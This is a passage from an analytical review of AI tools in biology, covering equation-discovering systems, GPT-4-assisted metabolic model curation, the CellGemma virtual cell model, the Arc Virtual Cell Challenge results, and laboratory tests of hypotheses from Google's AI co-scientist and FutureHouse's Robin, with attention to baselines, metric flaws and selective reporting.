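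The team's own system, NIMMGen, repeatedly revises its programs in response to crashes and forecast errors. Its average error was 4.8 on US influenza data, compared with 8.8 for the best earlier language-model system. On COVID-19 cases in Bogotá, their average errors were nearly equal, at 334 and 339.

A model's forecast error can fall without the model describing the disease any better. In a typical influenza run, the error fell from about 28 to 6 over 32 revisions. The largest late improvement came when the program changed several things at once, including how it smoothed the numbers and converted infections into reported cases. Some of the gain may therefore have come from modelling how influenza is reported rather than how it spreads.

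Guan and colleagues also simulated social distancing in Bogotá and found that less contact led to fewer cases. This is a useful but weak sanity check, because almost any model in which infection depends on contact would pass it, including several with the wrong number of groups.

### Reading the literature before fitting the data

Some newer systems try to prevent senseless equations by first extracting rules from scientific text. For example, a rule that a certain molecule suppresses inflammation would exclude any equation in which more of that molecule causes more inflammation. In *Read Before You Fit*, Banerjee and Rahman (2026) describe P2C, a system that extracts such rules before fitting any numbers. They tested it on four published models of inflammation and immune regulation, using simulated data with and without noise.

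Adding the rules reduced the worst error in the form of the equations from 1.40 to 0.50 on clean data and from 13.1 to 1.1 on noisy data. The larger gain with noise makes sense, because noisy data exclude fewer wrong equations and leave more for the text to exclude. However, the text described the same systems that P2C had to recover in the test. For a poorly understood cell, the literature may omit the decisive interaction or describe it incorrectly, and a wrong rule would exclude the right equation before the data could support it.

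MEDA, a system from the University of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute of Science, also starts from published papers. According to Ynetnews' *Newton, Meet AI*, it turns their verbal descriptions into variables and constraints, then combines language models with mathematical search to produce differential equations. The study passed peer review and its code is public. People can examine the equations and test them in a laboratory, which they could not do with a black box that outputs only numbers. Someone still has to check the equations, because they can be wrong, as they were in the faulty epidemic models.

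### AI systems that correct genome-scale models

For models with thousands of reactions, AI has so far been more convincing as an assistant to curators than as the sole author. To produce Human2, Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 to check all 26,246 gene-reaction pairs in Human1. For each pair, GPT-4 judged whether a database description of the gene's function matched the reaction.

| GPT-4's judgement | Pairs | What people did next |
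|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 7,774 | Kept as supported |
| Inconsistent | 2,195 | Reviewed by hand: 1,985 confirmed, 210 rejected |
| Inconclusive | 16,277 | Left out of further analysis |

The curators agreed with 90% of the flagged errors, and they had to read only about a twelfth of the pairs to find them. This division of labour is useful for a model that nobody can read in full. But the 90% doesn't measure how many errors GPT-4 missed. If 5% of the "consistent" pairs are wrong, almost 400 errors would remain among them. The descriptions were also too vague to judge 62% of all pairs.

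The project's code repository also runs automatic tests on every proposed change. They check for duplicate reactions and dead-end compounds, and confirm that the model can perform 57 metabolic tasks that a human cell must be able to perform. Nobody can merge a change that fails a test, so if an AI system broke an essential pathway while correcting a gene, the tests would block its change just as they would a person's.

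Human2 predicted essential genes in human cell lines better than Human1 did, and performed consistently well on separate databases that the team used to check for bias. One reason is that the curators corrected rules that wrongly joined genes with "or", which had given the simulated cells backup enzymes that real cells lack. The scores are still low, with Matthews correlation coefficients of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 across versions, compared with 0.83 for the *E. coli* model from EcoCyc. Experts also revised 775 reactions, so GPT-4's work doesn't account for all of the improvement.

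One reported gain, a 10% improvement in the match between genes and their described functions, deserves less weight because a language model assessed the match, and a language model's assessments had also guided the corrections. Knockout experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on how GPT-4 reads a database entry.

Other groups are using AI to fill gaps. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) reports preliminary work on the bacterium *Clostridium butyricum*, in which language models suggested what curators should look at. The paper says this could save a lot of manual effort, but that would not show that the suggestions are correct. *MetaGEM* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts which compounds an enzyme acts on and assembles the predictions into a metabolic model. Its models of three bacteria were good at predicting growth on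 many foods, while networks built with older methods had too many gaps to simulate growth on most of them. All three species are well studied, so the result is only a first step towards modelling obscure ones.

The largest test of automatic repair comes from *Beyond Action Entropy*, which describes a neural network, not a general-purpose language model, that adds and removes reactions in draft models of microbes. Training rewarded the network when its repaired model matched laboratory records of which nutrients an organism can use. In the test, the network received only a draft model and information about the organism's proteins. None of the 2,212 test models came from a species in the training data.

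With one attempt per model, the program produced a repair that matched all the recorded growth results 7.8% of the time. With 32 attempts, at least one repair matched in 20.1% of cases. The growth results are real measurements on unfamiliar species, which makes the test harder and more relevant than recovering a textbook network. But no corrected version of these models exists to compare the repairs with, and different repairs can match the same growth results, as with gap-filling.

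The 7.8% figure is more relevant for an organism with no growth data. A company could ask for 32 repairs but would have to grow the organism on the test nutrients to find out whether any matched.

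## Neural networks that predict cell responses without a readable mechanism

A virtual cell is a trained neural network, and nearly all the evidence about it has to come from testing its predictions. When an AI system repairs a metabolic model, the result is still a list of reactions, and a biochemist can look up any of them. A virtual cell has no such list, so there are no atoms to balance, units to compare or enzyme speeds to measure in a laboratory.

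Some researchers are trying to add structure to these networks. *VCLMU* (2026) describes a network that represents a cell as a set of "latent mechanism units" and predicts how silencing a gene changes each one. But the network learns from data what each unit represents, so the word "mechanism" is no evidence that a unit matches a real process in the cell.

### The task and how one model learns it

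Researchers usually measure gene expression, the amount of RNA a cell has made from each of its genes. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they silence different genes in different cells and then measure the RNA in each cell separately. The measurement destroys the cell, so they can't observe the same cell before and after silencing a gene. Instead, they compare cells with a silenced gene to untreated cells, called controls.

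*OCOO-T* (2026) defines the task as learning to predict $x_p$, the list of expression values in a perturbed cell, from the perturbation $p$ and information about the cell type. Biologists are interested in the change, $x_p - x_c$, where $x_c$ is the same list for a control cell. For a human cell, this change has about 20,000 entries, most of them close to zero.

Google DeepMind released one such model, CellGemma, in December 2026. To build it, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues took Gemma, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on 564 million single-cell measurements (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). They wrote each cell as a sequence of gene names. Ordinary language models split a name like GPNMB into fragments, so the team gave each gene its own token (a unit of text). They then trained the model on ten datasets covering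 15,905 perturbations in 235 cell lines, which are cell populations that laboratories keep growing indefinitely.

The model does not predict the whole response. Many perturbations stress cells in similar ways, so the average response in a dataset is already a fair guess. CellGemma receives that average as an input and learns only the residual, which is how far a particular cell departs from it. Suppose a gene's expression is 20 in untreated cells and falls by 6 on average, but by 10 in one cell line:

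$$\underbrace{-10}_{\text{response}} = \underbrace{-6}_{\text{average}} + \underbrace{(-4)}_{\text{residual}}$$

CellGemma should then list this gene among those that fall by more than average. According to *CellGemma*, a Korean summary of the project (Park, 2026), the model outputs a ranked list of such genes, and a small second network converts the list into amounts. The team trained the second network separately for each dataset.

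### Baselines that deep models failed to beat

The *Mycoplasma* growth-rate test had a 94% baseline that a whole-cell model could not match, and virtual cells have had the same trouble. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared seven neural networks with very simple predictions on a dataset in which researchers had switched on two genes at once. One of the simple predictions just adds up the effects of switching on each gene alone:

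$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B$$

If switching on gene A raises a third gene's expression by 3 and switching on gene B raises it by 2, the baseline predicts a rise of 5 for switching on both. It can't predict interactions between A and B, such as B having no further effect once A is on. Even so, Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) reports that all seven networks had larger errors than this baseline and that none did better than predicting no change.

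Wang and colleagues cite other studies in which linear models, standard statistical summaries and simple measurements of how many cells survive did about as well as complex networks.

Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep learning perturbation models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics* (2026) that the usual metrics were miscalibrated. Roughly, a metric is well calibrated if a very good prediction scores clearly better on it than an uninformative one, and some popular metrics fail that test.

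An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose silencing a gene raises the expression of 10 out of 1,000 genes by 2 units each and leaves the others unchanged. The score is the average squared difference between prediction and measurement, so lower is better. Each measurement has a random error of about 0.3 units, so the squared error averages about 0.09.

| Prediction | Score on all 1,000 genes | Score on the 10 changed genes |
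|---|---|---|
| No gene changes | 0.13 | 4.09 |
| A model that finds the 10 genes but is off by 0.25 on every gene | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A repeat of the same experiment | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Every gene rises by 2 | 4.05 | 0.09 |

Across all 1,000 genes, the baseline prediction that no gene changes scores better than the model. It also scores better than a repeat of the experiment, even though the repeat is more informative than a guess. The metric adds up small errors on the 990 genes that didn't change, and these outweigh the results on the 10 that did. So a network could score worse than the baseline and still capture much of the biology.

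Scoring only the changed genes fixes this problem but ignores false alarms, so the absurd prediction that every gene rises by 2 gets the best score in the last column. Knowing which 10 genes to score also requires the results of the experiment, which a scientist using the model to avoid the experiment would not have.

Correlations can also mislead, because active genes mostly stay active after a perturbation. If three genes have expression values of 100, 50 and 10 before a perturbation and 90, 55 and 12 after it, predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.99 with the measured values. Many researchers therefore use Pearson delta, which correlates the predicted changes with the measured changes. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), all the models' predictions still correlated highly with overall expression on a genome-wide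 dataset, but their scores for predicting changes were much lower than on two smaller datasets. On one of the smaller datasets, the models' ranking depended strongly on the metric.

The reply therefore seems right that some of the early poor results reflected the metrics as much as the networks, but it doesn't show that the networks were good. Park reports that when Wang and colleagues retrained earlier models under equal conditions and scored them on changes, most still did worse than the average response. That baseline predicts the same thing whichever gene the laboratory silences, so it is useless for choosing between genes, and a model that does worse than it on a fair metric has a real problem.

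### The 2025 challenge and its scoring

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up a public contest to measure progress. It silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 300,000 cells, and published some of the results for training. Teams had to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, and Arc scored them in three ways:

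- **Perturbation discrimination** asked whether the predicted response to silencing a gene was closer to the true response for that gene than to the true responses for other genes. Predicting the average every time does badly here.
- **Differential expression** asked whether the model named the right genes as rising or falling.
- **Mean absolute error** was the average size of the mistake across all genes.

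Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. Arc did not deduct points for this, so these teams could raise their discrimination score by making their predictions bigger, with no penalty for the larger errors.

To see why, consider two silenced genes, A and B, and their effects on two other genes. The true effect of silencing A is (4, 4) and that of silencing B is (1, −1). A model predicts (1, 1) for A. The contest measured distance by adding up the differences:

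| Prediction for A | Distance to true A | Distance to true B | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | B (wrong) |
| (10, 10) | 6 + 6 = 12 | 9 + 11 = 20 | A (right) |

Multiplying the prediction by ten turns a failure into a success, although the prediction is now twice as far from the truth. In general, if a team multiplies its predicted changes $p_i$ by a very large number s, the distance to a candidate response t becomes

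$$\sum_i |s\,p_i - t_i| = s\sum_i |p_i| - \sum_i \text{sign}(p_i)\,t_i$$

as long as no $p_i$ is zero. The first sum is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on whether the model got the directions right, with more weight on genes that really changed a lot. Directions are useful information, and Arc wrote that the behaviour was not "a bug per se". But a biologist who read the winning numbers as predicted amounts of RNA could be badly misled.

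gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models. The final winners needed more than this trick, since they also had to find the right genes. Still, the third-placed team chose its scaling factors to suit the discrimination metric, and the second-placed team designed its approach around the fact that this metric carried about twice the weight of differential expression.

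During the contest, Arc added a second prize for the best average rank across seven metrics. A team from the company Altos Labs won it.

The results did little to settle whether large networks are necessary. The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three metrics, so it gave its model simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry that finished 15th using a type of regression from 1970. The company attributed the result mostly to a few other Perturb-seq datasets, which took weeks to clean.

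Turbine also pointed out that the 300,000 cells are not independent data points. The cells in each group are very alike, so the contest had roughly one data point per silenced gene: 150 for training, 50 for the public leaderboard and 100 for the final ranking. The 150 training points are very little for a network with billions of weights to learn from, and 100 points are not many for telling close competitors apart.

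### New cell lines in 2026

In the 2025 contest, teams had already seen how the test cells responded when other genes were silenced. For 2026, Arc silenced genes in six cell lines from different tissues and published none of the responses in advance. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), each team received measurements of the untreated cells and a list of genes, and could train its model on any other data. Scores on three of the cell lines appeared on the public leaderboard, and scores on the other three decided the winners. Arc also scored the final entries on six metrics instead of three, because the narrower set had encouraged teams to optimise for the metrics instead of the biology.

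This is a better test of what a laboratory needs, since many important human cells are rare or hard to grow. It is a little easier than it sounds because, although the cells were new, public data already covered most of the perturbations. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, 277 of the 300 genes in the final already appeared in public data on a leukaemia cell line, and 298 in data on two other lines.

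A laboratory at Illumina (2026), the DNA sequencing company, won first prize with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. Illumina had its own perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. FlowState had no experiments of its own, so it combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

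All five top teams began with responses measured in other cells, then adjusted them to suit the new cell line. Even Xaira, which had a large network trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the network's output with measured responses and corrected it statistically. The obvious baseline is therefore to copy the response from another cell line without adjusting it. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said at the award event that current models did not yet add much to that baseline.

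According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's analysis found that the ten best models on the leaderboard predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. When the same gene was silenced, the similarity between cell lines was 0.77 to 0.89 in the predictions, compared with 0.55 in the measurements. The models had learned what cells have in common but too little about how cell types differ.

Some of that gap could be measurement noise. Random error makes two measured responses look less alike than they are, while a model's predictions need not contain such error. If the similarity is a correlation and two repeats of the same experiment correlate at 0.7, a true similarity of 0.79 would be measured as 0.55. The similarity among the most varied models' predictions would then be about right. Ruling this out would require comparing the models with a figure corrected for noise.

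The models also predicted far too many changes. In the leaderboard cell lines, silencing a gene typically caused detectable changes in 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if the 500 included all 44, at least 91% of its predictions would be wrong by that standard. Xaira's model was closer, at 122 to 136. Here too the experiment may have missed real changes that were too small to detect, but probably not hundreds per silenced gene. This is a serious weakness for a biologist who wants a short list of genes to investigate, and even the winning model had it.

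### CellGemma against the average

Wang and colleagues tested CellGemma in 32 held-out settings, which differed in what was missing from the training data. In some, it was the drug or the silenced gene. In others, it was the cell line, the donor, or the whole mechanism by which a group of drugs works. These settings differ a great deal in difficulty, so a laboratory should look at the one that resembles its own problem.

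The main score was the correlation between predicted and measured changes, divided by the highest correlation that noise allows. If two repeats of an experiment agree only partly, no model can be expected to match one of them perfectly. If the highest achievable correlation is 0.8, for example, a model that reaches 0.4 scores 50%.

| | Share of achievable signal |
|---|---|
| CellGemma | 49% |
| Average response | 33% |
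| Best published model with broad coverage | 31% |

Park adds that CellGemma beat the average response in all 32 settings. This clearly improves on the earlier record, and the team deserves credit for making the baseline central to the comparison. However, CellGemma receives the average as an input, so its own contribution is closer to the 16 points between 33% and 49%. The model still misses about half of the achievable signal.

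The claim that CellGemma is the only broad-coverage model to beat the average is also narrow, because only two of the nine methods compared (CellGemma and eight others) could run in all 32 settings. Someone who cares only about silencing genes, for example, should compare CellGemma with models built for that purpose.

### From a virtual screen to the laboratory

The team then used CellGemma to look for a new way to make thyroid cancer cells produce more of a surface marker called GPNMB. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack any cell carrying a chosen marker. They work well against some blood cancers but less well against solid tumours, partly because many tumour cells carry too little of the marker.

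*New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that researchers ran more than a million simulations covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs. They then tested some of the suggested perturbations on real cells, all of them absent from the data used to train and evaluate the model. Some of the compounds raised GPNMB on the cell surface and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells. The effect varied, and the compounds added almost nothing in TPC-1, one of three thyroid cancer cell lines.

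The model made these predictions before anyone had the measurements, and they concern an outcome a doctor might care about. Turbine had argued for testing virtual cells on such outcomes, since RNA is only an indirect sign of what a cell is doing. But the experiment does not test the model's predictions across all 20,000 genes, and a compound could raise GPNMB for reasons largely unrelated to the rest of the predicted response.

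A screen like this can be valuable even when most of its suggestions fail. Suppose 15 of the 15,000 drugs work, and a model flags all 15 along with 1% of the others. Only 9% of the roughly 165 flagged drugs work, but that is about 90 times the 0.1% success rate of picking drugs at random. To find out how much CellGemma contributed, one would compare the success rate of its picks with that of drugs chosen at random, by an expert, or by a simple measure of chemical similarity.

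### Changing the spelling of a molecule

Researchers can also test an opaque model without new measurements by changing the input in a way that shouldn't affect the prediction. CellGemma receives a drug's structure as text in a notation called SMILES, which allows several correct spellings of the same molecule. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or OCC. A model that had learned chemistry should give the same prediction for both spellings.

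Ouyang (2026), in *CellGemma isn't mechanistic*, tested the model on panobinostat, a cancer drug whose effects it predicts well. Shuffling the order of the atoms in the text describing the molecule made the predicted response much less specific. Merely writing out the double bonds weakened the response more than deleting the part of the molecule that makes the drug work. Ouyang concluded that CellGemma had memorised strings of text. The model's predictions for drugs that work in the same way but look different were also no more similar than its predictions for drugs picked at random.

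Another of Ouyang's tests used anisomycin, a drug that stalls ribosomes. In real cells, the stress signal from colliding ribosomes is strongest at intermediate doses, because at high doses no moving ribosomes remain to run into the stalled ones. CellGemma predicted that the relevant stress response would change by less than 3% at any dose, and it did not distinguish between doses above 5 micromolar, the highest dose in its training data.

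One researcher ran these tests on a few drugs, and the first problem doesn't arise if the standard spelling is always used. The results also need to be reconciled with the thyroid experiment, in which some drugs new to the model had the effects it predicted. Those drugs may have been similar enough to familiar ones, in text as well as in structure. If so, the model would be most reliable for drugs like those in its training data and least reliable for really novel ones, but the experiment was not designed to show that.

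### Predicting when a prediction will fail

A benchmark score is an average, but a laboratory usually needs to know about one gene or drug in one type of cell. In the 2026 contest, accuracy varied between cell lines. Silencing a gene typically changed the activity of 25 genes in one of the three final lines and 32 in another. In the third, a brain tumour line called U-87MG, it changed 102, and the models did markedly worse. A laboratory working on brain tumours could not have expected the accuracy reported for the other two lines.

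A modeller can often find the gaps in a mechanistic model, such as a missing reaction for taking up a sugar or an enzyme speed taken from a distant species, before trusting a prediction that depends on them. After a failure, the modeller can trace the cause, as Sanghvi and colleagues did when slow-growing mutants led them to three wrong enzyme speeds. When CellGemma fails on anisomycin, the cause might be the unfamiliar dose, the spelling of the molecule or the absence of anything in the network that corresponds to colliding ribosomes. Researchers cannot tell which by inspecting the network, so they have to run more tests.

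One rough guide to whether a prediction is reliable is how far the new case lies from the training data. Park notes that CellGemma's data come mostly from cancer cell lines and immune cells, and that its accuracy in other tissues is unconfirmed. But distance is hard to define for cells. U-87MG is also a cancer cell line, and no one could have told from that label that its responses were three or four times as broad as those of the other two lines.

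A more direct approach is a pilot test. Before relying on a model in liver cells, say, a laboratory could silence 20 genes chosen at random from those it cares about and compare the results with the model's predictions and with a baseline. If the model gets all 20 right, its true failure rate q could still be as high as about 14%, since

$$(1 - 0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$$

so a model that fails 14% of the time would pass such a test about one time in 20. The figure covers only genes drawn from the same list, in the same cells. If the laboratory then screens thousands of genes and follows up the most extreme predictions, it is no longer drawing at random, and its failure rate could be much higher.

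## Biological mechanisms proposed by AI and tested in the laboratory

Some AI systems propose a single explanation in ordinary prose, for example of how a piece of DNA spreads between bacteria or why a drug might help a diseased cell. These proposals are easy to read, but an AI system can write far more of them than a laboratory can test.

### A puzzle with an unpublished answer

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of programs built on the language model Gemini. Some propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best ones. The system is hard to test because an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, as Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. The biologists on the team, at Imperial College London, avoided this delay by giving the system a question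 about bacteria whose answer they had already found but not yet published.

The puzzle concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, make their own heads but not tails. Any one phage can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet identical cf-PICIs appear in many species. The Imperial team's experiments showed that cf-PICIs spread between species because their tailless heads leave the cell and join tails from various phages, including phages that infect other species.

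The co-scientist returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top-ranked one was that the heads can interact with a wide range of phage tails. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that this took two days. The laboratory result worked like held-out data. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer.

How surprising the answer was depends on what information the system already had. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that the team gave it a paper they had published in 2023, which described how this family of elements takes tails from phages. At the time, the team thought an element could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. Reaching the answer required dropping that restriction, and the system may have done so simply by not taking it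 into account. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

The other AI systems the team tried still failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. It would also be useful to ask microbiologists who had read the 2023 paper but never worked on the puzzle how they would solve it. If most of them suggested taking tails from a wider range of phages, the result would show that the system reads well, but not that it can make discoveries.

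The test also covered only one question, so it doesn't give a success rate. Gottweis and colleagues report that some of the system's other hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories, which is encouraging but doesn't mean those hypotheses are true. Because the experiments came first, the test doesn't show what would have happened if a laboratory had spent years following the system's advice.

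### Liver drugs chosen by an AI system and by a scientist

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested proposals whose results nobody knew in advance. The team asked the co-scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue made mostly of collagen. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, which make DNA pack more tightly; DNMT1, which adds chemical marks to DNA; and BRD4, which helps cells copy genes into RNA. For comparison, team member Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two other targets from the literature.

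The Stanford laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. The cells that made collagen also made a fluorescent protein, so a camera could track the scarring. Some organoids received normal medium, some received TGFβ (a signal that causes scarring), and some received both TGFβ and a drug. The team included drugs that had already prevented scarring in this system, to check that the test could detect an effective drug. They also counted cells, because a drug that killed the collagen-producing cells would also reduce the fluorescence.

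| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Reduced scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | AI co-scientist | 1 | Yes |
| BRD4 | AI co-scientist | 3 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | AI co-scientist | 1 | No, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

This is a good design because it includes a human competitor and reports the system's failure, but the competition was very small, with only five targets. If two of the five were going to work no matter who chose them, there are ten possible pairs, and in three of those both targets are on the AI system's list. The system would therefore do this well 30% of the time by luck. Peltz also had to pick targets that the system had not picked, so if he chose second, the system may already have taken the best-known options.

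Critics questioned the novelty of this work too. Kowatek quotes Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, who said the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic". But Dolan (2025) reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery that took humans a decade* that Peltz searched more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and found only two that directly investigated vorinostat, the successful HDAC drug. Both claims can be true, because a class of drugs can be familiar even if one drug in it has hardly been tested in the liver.

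### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, an independent AI laboratory in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that proposes experiments and analyses their results. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease and ranked them. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallows debris in the eye. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more, then reviewed about 400 papers and listed 30 candidates.

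FutureHouse's own researchers did the laboratory work. They gave a drug to a standard line of retinal cells, waited an hour, added particles that glow in acid, and waited three more hours. Swallowed particles end up in an acidic compartment of the cell, so brighter cells should have swallowed more. Control cells received only the solvent used for the drugs, and the researchers excluded dead cells from the analysis.

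One drug in the first round, Y-27632, increased the signal. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin used this result to propose more drugs. The best in the second round was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

The estimated size of ripasudil's effect depended on who analysed the data. Robin's analysis program found that the drug increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later summary, gives the AI figure as 1.89-fold. Both analyses showed an increase, but anyone comparing drugs by effect size would have needed the human check.

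The researchers also gave ripasudil an advantage over Y-27632 by testing it at five times the concentration (100 micromolar compared with 20). Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that a definitive comparison would require testing more doses. Robin had suggested using fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used particles derived from *E. coli* because these were available. A drug that helps retinal cells swallow bits of bacteria may not help them as much with the debris they swallow in the eye.

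It is unclear how many other drugs failed, because sources differ on how many were tested. The 2025 paper reports testing five candidates and then ten. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten for the first round. The paper's list of drugs contains 21 compounds, two of which the team used as a combination. That makes 20 treatments, which fits two rounds of ten better than rounds of five and ten. *Put the Lab in the Loop* counts two drugs as effective, which would be two out of either 15 or 20.

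One paper in Robin's search had already shown that Y-27632 makes retinal cells from some human donors engulf more material. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, Robin's contribution was to propose ROCK blockers for the dry form of the disease because of this effect. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team did not consider the proposal a bold leap that would astonish experts.

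The evidence became stronger in 2026, when the team published a revised paper in *Nature*. Rodriques and colleagues report that the paper includes tests in primary human cells, which come more directly from human tissue than standard laboratory lines. It also describes Robin's less familiar idea of increasing swallowing by altering the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug, KL001. The team knows of no earlier proposal of this mechanism, so the objection that the answer was already in the literature is weaker here than for ripasudil. But KL001 had never been used in humans, so it is further than ripasudil from becoming a treatment.

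### Whether a drug works and why it works

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) asks which level of claim an experiment supports, and discusses both the co-scientist and Robin. For ripasudil, there are at least four levels:

| Claim | What would test it | Evidence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug makes the cells brighter | Compare treated and untreated cells | Yes |
| The cells are brighter because they swallow more | Count swallowed particles under a microscope | Indirect |
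| Blocking ROCK is the reason | Try unrelated ROCK blockers, or remove ROCK itself | Partial: two blockers worked |
| The drug helps people with the disease | Clinical trials | None |

The second claim is easy to overlook. The particles glow in acid, so a drug that made the cell's compartment more acidic could brighten the cells without making them swallow more particles. Repeating the test with the same particles in other cells would not detect this problem.

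Robin also investigated why the first ROCK blocker worked. It proposed measuring RNA in the treated cells, and its analysis found that the gene *ABCA1*, which makes a pump that removes fats from the cell, was about three times as active as in untreated cells. Ghareeb and colleagues suggested that the pump could be a new drug target. The pump is a reasonable lead, but the measurement doesn't show that it helps the cells swallow more. The cells might make more of the pump because they have swallowed more, or the drug might affect the pump and swallowing separately.

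To choose between these explanations, the laboratory could silence *ABCA1* and then give the drug. Suppose untreated cells score 100 and treated cells score 175. If the score still rises to 175, the drug doesn't need the pump. If it stays at 100, and silencing the gene alone has no effect, the pump is probably necessary.

The liver study has a similar gap. TGFβ changes how cells package their DNA. Vorinostat reduced these changes by 91%, and all five effective treatments that the team studied in detail reduced them to some extent. Guan and colleagues concluded that the changes play an important role in fibrosis. But three of the five drugs block other proteins, including the receptor for TGFβ. Any drug that stops cells from responding to TGFβ would probably also prevent the changes that normally accompany the response, including any that do not cause scarring.

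The evidence about the target is stronger for BRD4, because three different drugs that block it all worked, which makes an unknown side effect a less likely explanation. The team also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they showed that the drugs can prevent scarring in organoids, but not that they can reverse it. Dolan reports that Peltz's laboratory is now testing whether vorinostat can remove existing scars, which is what most patients would need.

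A laboratory can often use a treatment without knowing why it works. The CellGemma compounds that helped immune cells kill thyroid cancer cells would be useful even if the explanation for their effect were wrong. A wrong mechanism becomes a problem when someone relies on it for the next step, for example if the company with the yeast uses it to choose a second gene to delete.

### Three confirmed enzymes and 450 others

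Predictions of what enzymes do are the clearest example of what a few successful experiments can hide. Each prediction proposes a small mechanism, namely that a certain protein catalyses a certain reaction. Modellers use these predictions to decide which reactions to include in a genome-scale model. Biologists label the reactions with EC numbers, four-part codes in which the first part gives the general type of reaction and the last part is the most specific.

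The precise function of about a quarter of the proteins in *E. coli* is unknown. In an earlier study, researchers used the neural network DeepECTransformer to assign complete EC numbers to 453 of these proteins. They tested three of the predictions on purified proteins and confirmed all three. If the other 450 predictions had also been correct, this would have been a breakthrough, because working out one such protein's function usually takes years.

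de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked all 453 predictions individually against databases and published experiments.

| What they found | Predictions |
|---|---|
| The protein database UniProt already listed the same function | 136 |
| The prediction was less precise than UniProt's entry | 27 |
| The prediction needed checking by hand | 290 |

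The first group includes 121 predictions that exactly match the EC number in UniProt. For 87% of these, or about 105, the number was already in the version of UniProt used to make the network's training data. These proteins were therefore not really unknown, and the network was repeating answers that could have been in its training data.

Some of the remaining predictions were wrong for reasons that a specialist could recognise without doing an experiment. For example, the network predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not produce. In other cases, biologists already knew that a different protein did the job and that the cell had no backup for it. The network also assigned the same specific function to several proteins and confused paralogs, which are related proteins that arose through gene duplication and may now do different things.

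Even a prediction confirmed in the laboratory could be misleading. One of the three tested proteins, YciO, resembles an enzyme called TsaC and could carry out the same reaction in a test tube. But *E. coli* needs TsaC to live even though it also has YciO, so YciO evidently can't do TsaC's job in the cell. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point out that a protein's ability to take part in a reaction doesn't prove that this is its role in the organism. The knockout result was more informative than the test-tube experiment because it addressed YciO's role in the cell.

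The re-examination depended on human judgement, and the team marked some predictions as uncertain rather than wrong. A few of those may turn out to be real discoveries. Still, de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues concluded that such methods mostly fail to make new predictions. They could find this out because the full list of predictions was available, whereas the three laboratory tests alone would have looked like a complete success.

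### How much one passed test shows

A similar problem arises whenever a laboratory tests many proposals and reports mainly the best. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 drugs, of which 10 really work. The laboratory's test detects 80% of the drugs that work, but 10% of the useless ones also pass because of noise. Eight working drugs and nine useless ones pass, so only 8 out of 17, or 47%, of the apparent successes are real. In general,

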